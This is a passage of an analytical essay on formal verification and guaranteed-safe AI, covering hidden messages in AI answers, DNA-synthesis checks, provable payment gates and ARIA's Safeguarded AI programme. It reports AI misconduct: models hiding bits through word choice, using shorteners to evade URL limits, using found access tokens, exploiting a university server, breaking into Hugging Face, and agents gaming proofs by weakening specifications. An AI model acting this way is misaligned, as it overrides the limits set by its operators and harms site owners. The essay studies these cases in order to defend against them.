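She maintains that guaranteed-safe AI can still contain a very capable system while people get useful answers out of it. One worry is that the AI might hide messages in its answers. Her remedy is a second proof, that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which is a choice worth one bit of information. A timetable problem with a rule for breaking ties has a unique answer, so the remedy fits it well. An email to a hotel does not. If a message has 20 places where either of two words would do, the AI can choose among

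$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

versions and so pass 20 bits to anyone who knows the code. Ammann suggests limiting the amount of choice where uniqueness is too much to ask, but a strict limit soon produces form letters.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is necessary however hard it is. Because a computer has finitely many states, they say, if no proof exists that it is safe, then some way of making it unsafe must exist, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This is correct for a modelled computer and a definite property, since a checker with unlimited time could go through every state and end with either a proof or a violation. But the argument applies only when there is a formal property to start from. It can show that an unverified login program might be unsafe in the long run, though it can't supply the missing definition of harm or make a model of the receptionist more accurate.

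### DNA synthesis: half closed, half open

DNA synthesisers are machines that turn a sequence of letters into a physical molecule. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a dangerous virus and hire a laboratory to make it. In their proposal, synthesisers would not operate without a proof of safety. The proposal depends on what "safety" means here, and the word has at least three possible meanings.

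The easiest is a list. Let $L$ be a list of sequences from known dangerous organisms. The machine refuses to make any stretch $w$ of DNA that differs from a listed sequence in $d$ places or fewer:

$$\forall w \in \text{Output}.\ \forall p \in L.\ \mathrm{dist}(w, p) > d$$

This is a statement about strings of letters, so engineers could prove it for the machine's software much as they would for a parser. Biology is needed only to choose $L$ and $d$. The theorem doesn't cover dangerous sequences unlike anything on the list.

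At the other extreme, the machine could require a proof that the sequence is harmless to humans. According to *Formal Verification is Overrated*, this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds says that scientists can't identify about 40% of the RNA in the human body, and that some recently discovered RNA in the gut assembles itself into rectangles for no known reason. A proof would also need quantum chemistry far beyond anything possible now. Dickson likewise says that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole body, molecule by molecule.

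Ammann replies that both critics are demanding precision where a cautious rule would do. To infect a person, a virus has to get into a cell. Let $V$ be the proteins that the sequence codes for and $H$ the proteins on the surface of human cells. A checker would allow the sequence only if

$$\forall v \in V.\ \forall h \in H.\ \neg\,\mathrm{enters}(v, h)$$

where $\mathrm{enters}(v, h)$ means that $v$ can use $h$ to get the virus inside. The checker has to model only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres, and can ignore the rest of the body. The rule is a sound over-approximation in spirit, since it treats everything that can enter a cell as dangerous.

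It would therefore forbid many things people want. Ammann accepts that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies, which use modified viruses to carry a gene into the patient's cells. Some vaccines work similarly. Her fuller plan is to allow a risky fragment once scientists have an antibody that neutralises the protein, and to refuse it only where no antibody is possible. That would bring back some of the therapies, but it would also require an antibody database, local production and constant monitoring for threats. She says the full plan is too hard for current capabilities.

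False alarms would make the checker reject more viruses. If a virus codes for 30 proteins and human cells display about 3,000, the checker must examine 90,000 pairs. With one false alarm per 10,000 pairs, a harmless virus would trigger nine on average, so almost no virus would pass.

The rule also misses bacteria that do harm without entering cells, and diseases of wheat or cattle that could be catastrophic without infecting anybody. A virus that can't enter human cells today may evolve until it can. Even for today's viruses, the rule is sound only if $\mathrm{enters}$ is never false for a virus that can enter human cells. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a checker that modelled only bare proteins could wrongly return false for them. Software that predicts protein interactions well on average doesn't provide the required bound, because it may still be wrong about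 the pair that lets a dangerous virus in.

Ammann is right that nobody needs to simulate a body, and entry into a cell is a much better target for proof than harm. But entry still depends on how molecules behave, not just on the letters in a sequence, and the critics are right that biology can't yet support the proof.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in the laboratory is the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, on hardware that people can trust not to have been tampered with. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's keys, and perhaps destroy the dangerous material. They admit that an attacker could exploit this to disable machines. For now, the list is the only version of the rule that engineers could prove, and doing so would be worthwhile.

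### Proofs about permitted actions

No one can prove that the travel agent does no harm, but it is possible to prove that some of its actions comply with a formal rule. In what Tegmark and Omohundro call a provable contract, secure hardware checks each action against the rule before it happens, and the AI that requested the action can remain a black box.

Take an agent that does a household's shopping on £200 a week. The agent never sees the bank card. It can only send a request to pay an amount $a$ to a shop $p$, and a small program, the gate, holds the card. Let $s$ be the total spent so far this week and $P$ the set of shops that the user has approved. The gate pays if and only if

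$$a > 0 \ \land\ p \in P \ \land\ s + a \le 200$$

and then adds $a$ to $s$. The property to prove is that $s$ never exceeds 200. It holds at the start of the week, when $s$ is 0. If the gate pays, the new total is $s + a$, which the rule has just limited to 200. If it refuses, $s$ stays the same. Nothing in this argument depends on how the agent chose $a$ and $p$, so it covers a confused agent, a malicious one, and one that has just read a hostile web page.

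Without the condition $a > 0$, an agent that had spent its £200 could request a payment of −£1,000, bring the recorded total down to −£800 and then spend another £1,000. The proof above would still hold, because $s$ would never exceed 200, but an attempt to prove the same limit for the money that actually leaves the account would fail. The gate must also check and record each payment in one indivisible step. Otherwise two requests for £150 could arrive together, and both would pass against a total of zero. An attempted proof that allowed for simultaneous requests would fail, since $s$ could then reach 300. Proving a weekly limit would not rule out the agent spending £200 just before midnight on Sunday and £200 just after, because that satisfies the specification. A user who wanted to prevent this would need to specify a limit over any seven days.

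The theorem leaves a lot uncovered:

- The agent can buy £200 of useless things every week.
- A subscription may pass the gate once and then charge the card every month without passing it again.
- An approved shop may be dishonest, or a criminal may have taken over its account.
- The agent may find another way to pay. If the card number appears in an old email, the agent can type it into any website.
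- The agent may persuade the user to raise the limit.
- Many harmful actions are free. The false police tip cost nothing.

Claude Mythos 5 took such a second route in one evaluation, Search Engine Journal reports. It found working access tokens in a settings file that a local government's map sends to every browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. A gate's designers must therefore ensure that no usable credential exists anywhere else the agent can look. The last route to more money is persuasion, which Tegmark and Omohundro address with contracts about changing contracts. For instance, a rule that a higher limit takes effect only after two days gives the user time to reconsider.

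Permission rules for data are trickier than payment caps. A user might want a guarantee that nothing from the mailbox reaches strangers. The gate could refuse to send messages to unapproved recipients once the agent has opened the mailbox. But fetching a web page also sends a message, because the agent has to give the server a URL, which can contain text copied from an email. A limit on URL length doesn't fully solve this. Some of Anthropic's fetching tools had one, and several models used URL shorteners to get around it. The gate would have to restrict fetching as well, and then the agent couldn't look up a restaurant that a friend recommended by email. The designers could instead let one agent read the mail and pass another agent only a choice from a fixed menu, which would leak at most three bits per choice if the menu listed eight restaurants.

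Rules like these would have prevented much of what Claude did on real websites, at a price:

| What Claude did | A rule that a gate could enforce | What the rule costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted real forms | Only a person can press "submit" | Somebody must be present for every booking |
| Used tokens that it found on public sites | The agent may use only credentials that its user supplied | Breaks sites that give every visitor a token |
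| Ran commands through a flaw in a university's server | The agent may contact only approved servers | Fails if the university's server is on the list |

The university case is the most troublesome. Claude Mythos Preview had a legitimate reason to use the server, which hosted a public analysis tool. The gate could separate proper requests from improper ones only if its rules accounted for a flaw that the university itself had presumably missed. Anthropic has since added measures that detect and block such behaviour, and they stopped every reported case in the company's tests. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports the company's view that alignment training alone may not be enough to prevent unintended actions, so layers of safeguards, restricted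 access and monitoring are necessary. A proved gate would be a good layer. It would guarantee the user's bank balance to within £200 a week, but the other layers would have to handle all other risks.

### How a loop turns a tool into an agent

*Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that developers could not avoid the difficulty of verifying agents for long by building only tools, which answer a question and then stop. As soon as a company releases a tool, somebody will ask it which action would be best and have it write the answer as commands for a robot. A few lines of code can then carry out the commands, report the result and ask again. Hatfield-Dodds considers this trivial loop the only general difference between a tool and an agent.

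The loop also undermines proofs about single answers. For example, a verified adviser for the 100-litre tank might recommend letting in up to 10 litres, which its developers have proved safe when the tank is half full. If someone runs the adviser six times in a loop and lets in 10 litres each time, the 50 litres already in the tank plus the 60 added exceed its capacity, and it overflows even though each answer kept to the limit. The proof assumed a half-full tank, which was true only for the first round. A gate on the valve that checked the current level would have prevented the overflow, just as the payment gate keeps a running total instead of checking each purchase alone.

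The owner of a tank can insist on such a gate, but whoever writes a loop around a general-purpose tool decides what to connect it to, and may connect it to the whole web with no gate. To prevent this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose a global standard under which powerful hardware would not run any program that lacks a proof of compliance, so the loop's author could no longer opt out. Somebody would still have to write the specification that the hardware enforces, and for a program that can send any message to anyone, that specification again requires a formal definition of harm.

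## The case for starting with narrow targets

Nobody can yet write the specification for an agent that works all over the web, but engineers can write one for an SSH server or a valve controller. Many people who want guaranteed-safe AI therefore propose to start with systems like these. Their argument has five premises:

1. Proof will next succeed in domains that resemble the ones where it has succeeded before.
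2. AI lowers the cost of proofs more than it lowers the cost of modelling the world.
3. Verified components in narrow domains would prevent serious harm.
4. The tools and evidence from narrow domains will help with harder ones.
5. The work doesn't crowd out something better.

Not everybody needs all five. An electricity company benefits from safer substations even if the methods never work in harder domains. A researcher who cares only about containing very powerful AI needs the methods to carry over to those domains, because for that purpose a verified SSH server is mostly practice.

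### Does past success predict where proof will work next?

Researchers mostly chose to verify things they expected to be able to verify, so the successes alone are weak evidence that closed systems, accurate models and bounded attackers made the difference. Perhaps rich sponsors did, since a military agency paid for the HACMS helicopter and a chip company paid for the arithmetic proofs.

The failures are more informative. Verdi's servers crashed because of unverified code around the verified part, WPA2 was broken by an attack that neither of its proofs had modelled, and seL4 leaked secrets through hardware timing that its model left out. Each time, the theorem stayed true but one of its conditions didn't hold, a pattern that a shortage of money wouldn't produce.

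ARIA's original thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme, published in 2024, set out similar criteria for choosing domains. A suitable domain had to be "known in principle", so its difficulty couldn't come from missing science or from measurements that are hard to take. It also had to be "predictable in principle", which excludes systems where a tiny change in starting conditions can lead to a very different outcome. Domains that were hard only because they had many parts were welcome. None of the criteria covers attackers, which matters more now that the programme concentrates on cybersecurity.

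Andrew Dickson draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the record. A proof that a drone can't hurt anyone, or that a DNA synthesiser can't make smallpox, would be worth a lot of money even without concerns about AI. He argues that if such proofs were remotely practical, we could easily name several. We can't name any, so engineers should doubt that any are on the way.

This absence is weaker evidence if something else could explain it. Before 2026, nobody had proved that 123 popular open-source libraries could run their fuzz tests on any input without crashing, although that would have been valuable too. A formal model of the processor existed and the statements were easy to write, but experts would have needed far too long to write the proofs. Dickson's reasoning would have suggested that the task was probably impractical, but it became practical once AI agents learned to write the proofs.

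Some domains have no proofs because proving the property took too much work, even though people could write down both the property and the model. In others, nobody could write down the model, so there was nothing to prove. Reducing the work makes proofs practical only in the first kind of domain.

One way to tell which domains those are is to ask who could use a free machine that instantly proves or refutes any formal statement. A water company could use it immediately, because its engineers can state how fast the tank fills and what must not happen. A virologist who wanted to know whether a new DNA sequence is harmless would have no formal statement to enter. Dickson's drone is a mixed case. An engineer could enter the claim that the drone never crosses a certain boundary, given a limit on the wind, but nobody could enter the claim that it never hurts anyone, because that depends on who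 is standing underneath.

Proofs may also be missing because there was little demand for them. miTLS, the verified implementation of the web's encryption protocol, went largely unused because switching to it meant rewriting other programs. Companies that sell faulty software seldom pay for all the damage it does, so a proof can be worth a lot to society but little to the firm that would have to commission it. This possibility further weakens Dickson's inference, but it doesn't help proponents' case, because even cheap proofs can go unused.

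### Is proof getting cheaper faster than modelling?

ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals cites a 2025 benchmark with 12,504 formal specifications. Given only the specification, off-the-shelf language models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a great deal since, as the xv6 kernel shows. But the benchmark supplied every specification, so its scores measure only how well models write code and prove that it meets a specification, not how well they write the specification itself.

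Suppose that proof accounts for a share $p$ of a project's cost and that AI makes it $k$ times cheaper, while modelling costs the same as before. The project now costs

$$(1-p) + \frac{p}{k}$$

of what it used to. If $k$ is 30, a kernel whose cost was 90% proof falls to 13% of its old price, and a budget that once paid for one kernel pays for nearly eight. A verified plan for controlling epidemics, whose cost was 90% modelling, falls only to about 90%, and the budget still pays for one.

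AI is also reducing the work of modelling. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model, search the scientific literature for hypotheses and produce counterexamples likely to surprise the human expert. She doesn't want to automate the whole job, because errors could then enter the model, by mistake or through a misaligned AI, without anyone catching them.

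The best reason to think the gap between software and physical systems will last is that no program can confirm that a model leaves out nothing in the real world. A small checker can accept a million-line proof that nobody has read, but people have to read the model and compare it with measurements, and they don't read any faster than before. This work can delay software proofs too. According to ARIA, the behaviour of a processor's instructions is typically described only in hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that come to light when two implementations behave differently.

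Dickson doubts that AI will help much with modelling before it is too late. He points out that experts have already put something like millions of hours into physics, biology and brain scanning, and are still far from the models that the most ambitious proofs would need. Adding AI workers as good as human experts might not change that. AI's mathematical ability has since gone well beyond the level he had in mind, but it is of limited use where measurements are missing. A power grid is a more promising target because its physics is well understood, and much of the modelling consists of keeping track of a huge number of cables, substations and new rooftop solar panels.

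This is slightly awkward for proponents. If AI reduces the work of modelling as fast as the work of proof, the grid will be ready almost as soon as software, so there is less reason to begin with software. If it doesn't, software is the right place to begin, but moving on to other targets will be hard.

### How much harm would narrow targets prevent?

ARIA values a robust defence against pure cyber attacks (attacks on code alone) at £1 trillion a year or more. Its call cites a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost the world £5 trillion in 2020. If pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of that, they cost £1.5–2 trillion. But ARIA's valuation is for a complete solution, and a handful of verified components would provide only a small part of one.

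Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* suggests that companies are most at risk because they neglect updates and basic measures such as multi-factor authentication, not because attackers exploit vulnerabilities. The contrast is a little misleading, since an overdue update usually matters because the old version has a flaw that attackers can use. Proving that software has no such flaws would therefore help a firm that never patches, but not one whose administrator uses a weak password and no second factor.

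For infrastructure, the worst case matters more than the average. A town can cope with a lot of credit-card fraud, but not with a month without water. Ammann argues that securing power, water and transport would limit the damage a hostile person or a rogue AI could cause, which would help societies keep functioning while they adjust to powerful AI.

Verifying the software that an AI might attack protects the possible victims without making the AI any safer. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached its production database. A verified access layer might have kept them out if the flaw they used was in the verified part. But OpenAI would still have had models that break into other people's systems, and next time they might use a stolen password.

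A misaligned general-purpose system may not need to break into a server. If a company lets an AI system write its code and run its experiments, a verified server will carry out that system's commands because the company authorised them. The system could quietly sabotage a training run without breaking any access rule. Verified servers also don't stop a chatbot from talking people into things.

After the 2026 incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset. He warned in the *NCSC statement in response to recent incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations* that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. A verified sandbox around the AI would be one such safeguard. A verified gateway at a waterworks would protect the waterworks but wouldn't restrain the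 AI elsewhere.

Ammann doesn't claim that guaranteed-safe AI solves every AI risk. She has in mind AI systems that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm, and perhaps copy themselves onto the internet or do research on their own, but couldn't discover and exploit new physical principles just by computing. Containing such systems is far more ambitious than verifying an SSH server. Verifying narrow targets would prevent serious harm, but mostly of kinds that people already suffer, and much of the danger from misaligned general systems would remain.

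### What carries over to harder domains

Proof checkers carry over almost completely from one domain to another. A program that checks proofs about a parser can also check proofs about a water tank, as long as somebody has written the tank's equations in the checker's language. Libraries carry over where domains share a component. For example, a formal model of the RISC-V processor can support proofs about any software that runs on it, including the code that controls a pump.

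Methods of review also carry over from one project to another. The xv6 researchers learned to keep specifications in separate files and to automatically list every axiom the main theorem used, and engineers verifying a power grid's controller would want to do both.

Ammann points out that developers can reuse a world model and its specification for successive AI systems, which spreads the cost of building them. Engineers who have modeled a power grid, for example, can check this year's controller against that model and, after some updating, next year's as well. But the model wouldn't carry over to a different domain, such as a hospital.

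Evidence carries over least from narrow targets to broader ones. If a red team fails to break into a verified SSH server, that suggests the server's specification and the model of its processor are sound, but it isn't evidence that anyone can model a power grid. Evidence about a grid is also slow to gather, since its operator may wait ten years for the storm that exposes an error in the model.

ARIA's revised thesis of May 2026 distinguishes the scope of formal methods (the kinds of system they can describe) from their scale (how close verified products come to real deployment). Cybersecurity mostly tests scale, because a team could progress from a parser to a whole operating system without having to describe physical processes such as the weather or the flow of water through a pipe. Verifying grids and medical devices requires more scope.

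ARIA is separately funding work on a common mathematical language in which engineers could combine differential equations, random processes and digital logic. ARIA's programme thesis compares the most ambitious version of this language to the relational model, the 1970 idea behind most business databases. If the language works, it will probably help more with the harder domains than verifying more servers would.

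The cybersecurity teams may not use ARIA's own toolkit. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann invited applicants to use whatever AI and tools they could get. A team could succeed with Lean and a commercial language model, and nobody would learn much about the toolkit. This is a sensible way to get secure software quickly, but it weakens the connection between the narrow targets and the hard ones.

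In an interview with ARIA, David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, described another route, through the AI companies. ARIA will release its toolkit openly, and the companies could then train their models on tasks such as verifying a firewall. A proof checker is harder to game than a set of tests because the code has to be right in every case, though the xv6 agents still gamed it by weakening their specifications. Models trained this way might later help with grids and clinical trials.

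ARIA warned in its 2024 thesis that success in its machine-learning work would make AI less prone to accidents but also easier to misuse, so it required that work to take place in a secure environment.

### Does the work crowd out something better?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says he broadly supports using AI to develop verified software, but that it is no substitute for working on AI safety. He objects mainly to papers that claim too much, and he wants a portfolio of approaches. Ammann also wants a portfolio, one that offers the best feasible protection at each stage of AI's development, and she expects guaranteed-safe AI to work alongside existing safety methods. They would probably disagree about how much of the portfolio to devote to proof, though neither names a share.

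British public spending gives some idea of how funding is split between proof and other safety work. ARIA's programme has £59 million. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the government's AI Security Institute, had just over £27 million for some 60 projects in February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, The Straits Times reported. Proof is therefore getting a lot of money for a speculative method, but other work is still being funded. The money also comes from separate budgets, so cancelling ARIA's programme wouldn't automatically pay for alignment research.

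Skilled people may be scarcer than money. An expert in compiler proofs probably wouldn't otherwise be studying deception in language models. But some people could do either kind of work, including Ammann, who has spent nearly a decade working to make advanced AI go well.

In cybersecurity, the main alternative to proof is finding bugs and patching them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that British officials used frontier AI in a series of hackathons to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, all since patched. A central monitoring service has also helped cut the time departments take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. ITPro reports a total of more than 1,000 vulnerabilities from two pilot schemes.

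ARIA's cybersecurity teams each get around £3 million. Over the next year, patching will probably protect more systems per pound than proof. Ammann also favours patching, but each patch closes only one hole, and nobody knows how many are left. Proof looks better for a component that has millions of copies or that its owners can rarely update.

The worry about false confidence is harder to answer. Even a true theorem could lead people to make worse decisions than they would have made without it. A bank might put an AI agent in a verified sandbox and then give the agent the customer database because the sandbox is "proven safe". A minister might hear that Britain has a programme called Safeguarded AI and conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem.

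Proponents reply that they write down their method's assumptions, and ARIA requires this in its cybersecurity call. It rejects proposals with vague or inflated claims, requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, and judges them partly on how clearly they state their remaining assumptions. These rules help people who can read a specification, but the bank's managers and the minister may see only the word "verified".

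### ARIA's change of course

ARIA has had to judge these premises in deciding what to fund. Its 2024 thesis, written by Dalrymple, proposed building a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that would let an autonomous AI system operate only within guardrails that people had agreed on. AI would help to write the world model and find the proofs. The programme would demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or optimising clinical trials, and beat existing operations on both performance and robustness.

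Dalrymple designed each strand of the programme to answer a particular objection:

| Strand in 2024 | Objection to answer | What ARIA did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: modelling languages, proof checker, interfaces | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Expanded it and renamed it "tooling" |
| Machine learning | Training AI to meet such a specification wouldn't be competitive | Cancelled it |
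| Applications | The economy would adopt only mainstream AI | Redirected it to cybersecurity |

The larger hope was for an international agreement to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. In a simplified game-theoretic model, this could be the best choice for every rival power if scientists around the world agreed that the method could reduce the risk from rogue AI to an acceptable level in less than 15 years, while delivering more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

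ARIA set aside £5.4 million for a first round of work on physical applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams were taking part by April 2025. That June, ARIA called for full proposals to run the machine-learning strand. One non-profit would receive £18 million, according to ARIA's funding page.

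Dalrymple told ARIA's interviewer in November 2025 that every leading model of the previous 12 months had turned out more capable than he expected. He had come to think he would probably select no team for the new organisation, because ordinary AI models would soon have many of the skills it was supposed to develop. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked what would happen if they just stopped. The chief executive agreed, and ARIA abandoned the selection close to the application deadline.

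The £18 million went to the tooling strand. ARIA then dropped the planned second round of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, but let the first-round projects run to their scheduled end. One first-round team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

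ARIA's 2026 thesis gives two reasons for the change: AI had progressed faster than expected, and an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. According to ARIA's programme page, the physical applications were meant to show a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service, when it still seemed possible that developers would keep high-risk AI from open release. ARIA now considers that possibility ruled out.

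Faster progress was a good reason to cancel the machine-learning strand, and later events have supported Dalrymple's reasoning. Claude, a general-purpose model, wrote proofs for the xv6 kernel and the 123 libraries without help from a specialised British non-profit. But the same reasoning could count against ARIA's cybersecurity projects, since Anthropic and Theorem verified those libraries without ARIA. The best answer is probably that companies will choose targets that show off their models or serve their customers, so somebody else has to pay to verify a waterworks' gateway.

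The fading prospect of a consensus is a political reason, rather than one about what proof can do. Persuading the leading developers to keep superhuman AI behind gatekeepers was the part of the 2024 plan that dealt most directly with misaligned general systems. ARIA says it believes in the original vision as much as before, and at least one of the eight new cybersecurity projects is about containing AI agents. But most of what ARIA now plans to demonstrate would make the world harder to attack, without determining how companies run their most powerful models.

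The new order of domains begins with cybersecurity, followed by concurrent and distributed software, code verified against models of the hardware, and embedded systems. Energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices come last, although Dalrymple had hoped to begin with grids and supply chains.

By the end of 2027, when the programme finishes, ARIA wants credible demonstrations on systems that matter and an open-source toolkit for producing them. The cybersecurity projects run until the end of November that year. ARIA will judge them on the precision of their specifications, the realism of their threat models, their performance against the red team, and whether AI let them do substantially more than they could have without it. The call describes adoption as the ultimate test.

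Adoption may come too late for that deadline. If a team has taken no steps towards deployment within 12 months of finishing, which is late 2028 for a project that ends in November 2027, ARIA may give the commercial rights to somebody else or require the team to open-source the software. ARIA could therefore reach the end of the programme with excellent proofs and hardly any users. The results would be much more convincing if a water company were by then running a verified gateway on a live link, after a red team with full knowledge of the design had failed to get through.

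Even that wouldn't show that the method carries over to physical systems. A team would also have to use the toolkit to verify a controller together with a model of its pump or power converter, and engineers who know the equipment would have to agree that the model omits nothing important. ARIA hasn't yet decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027. It also lists as an open question whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, because the models' usefulness depends on their reliability.
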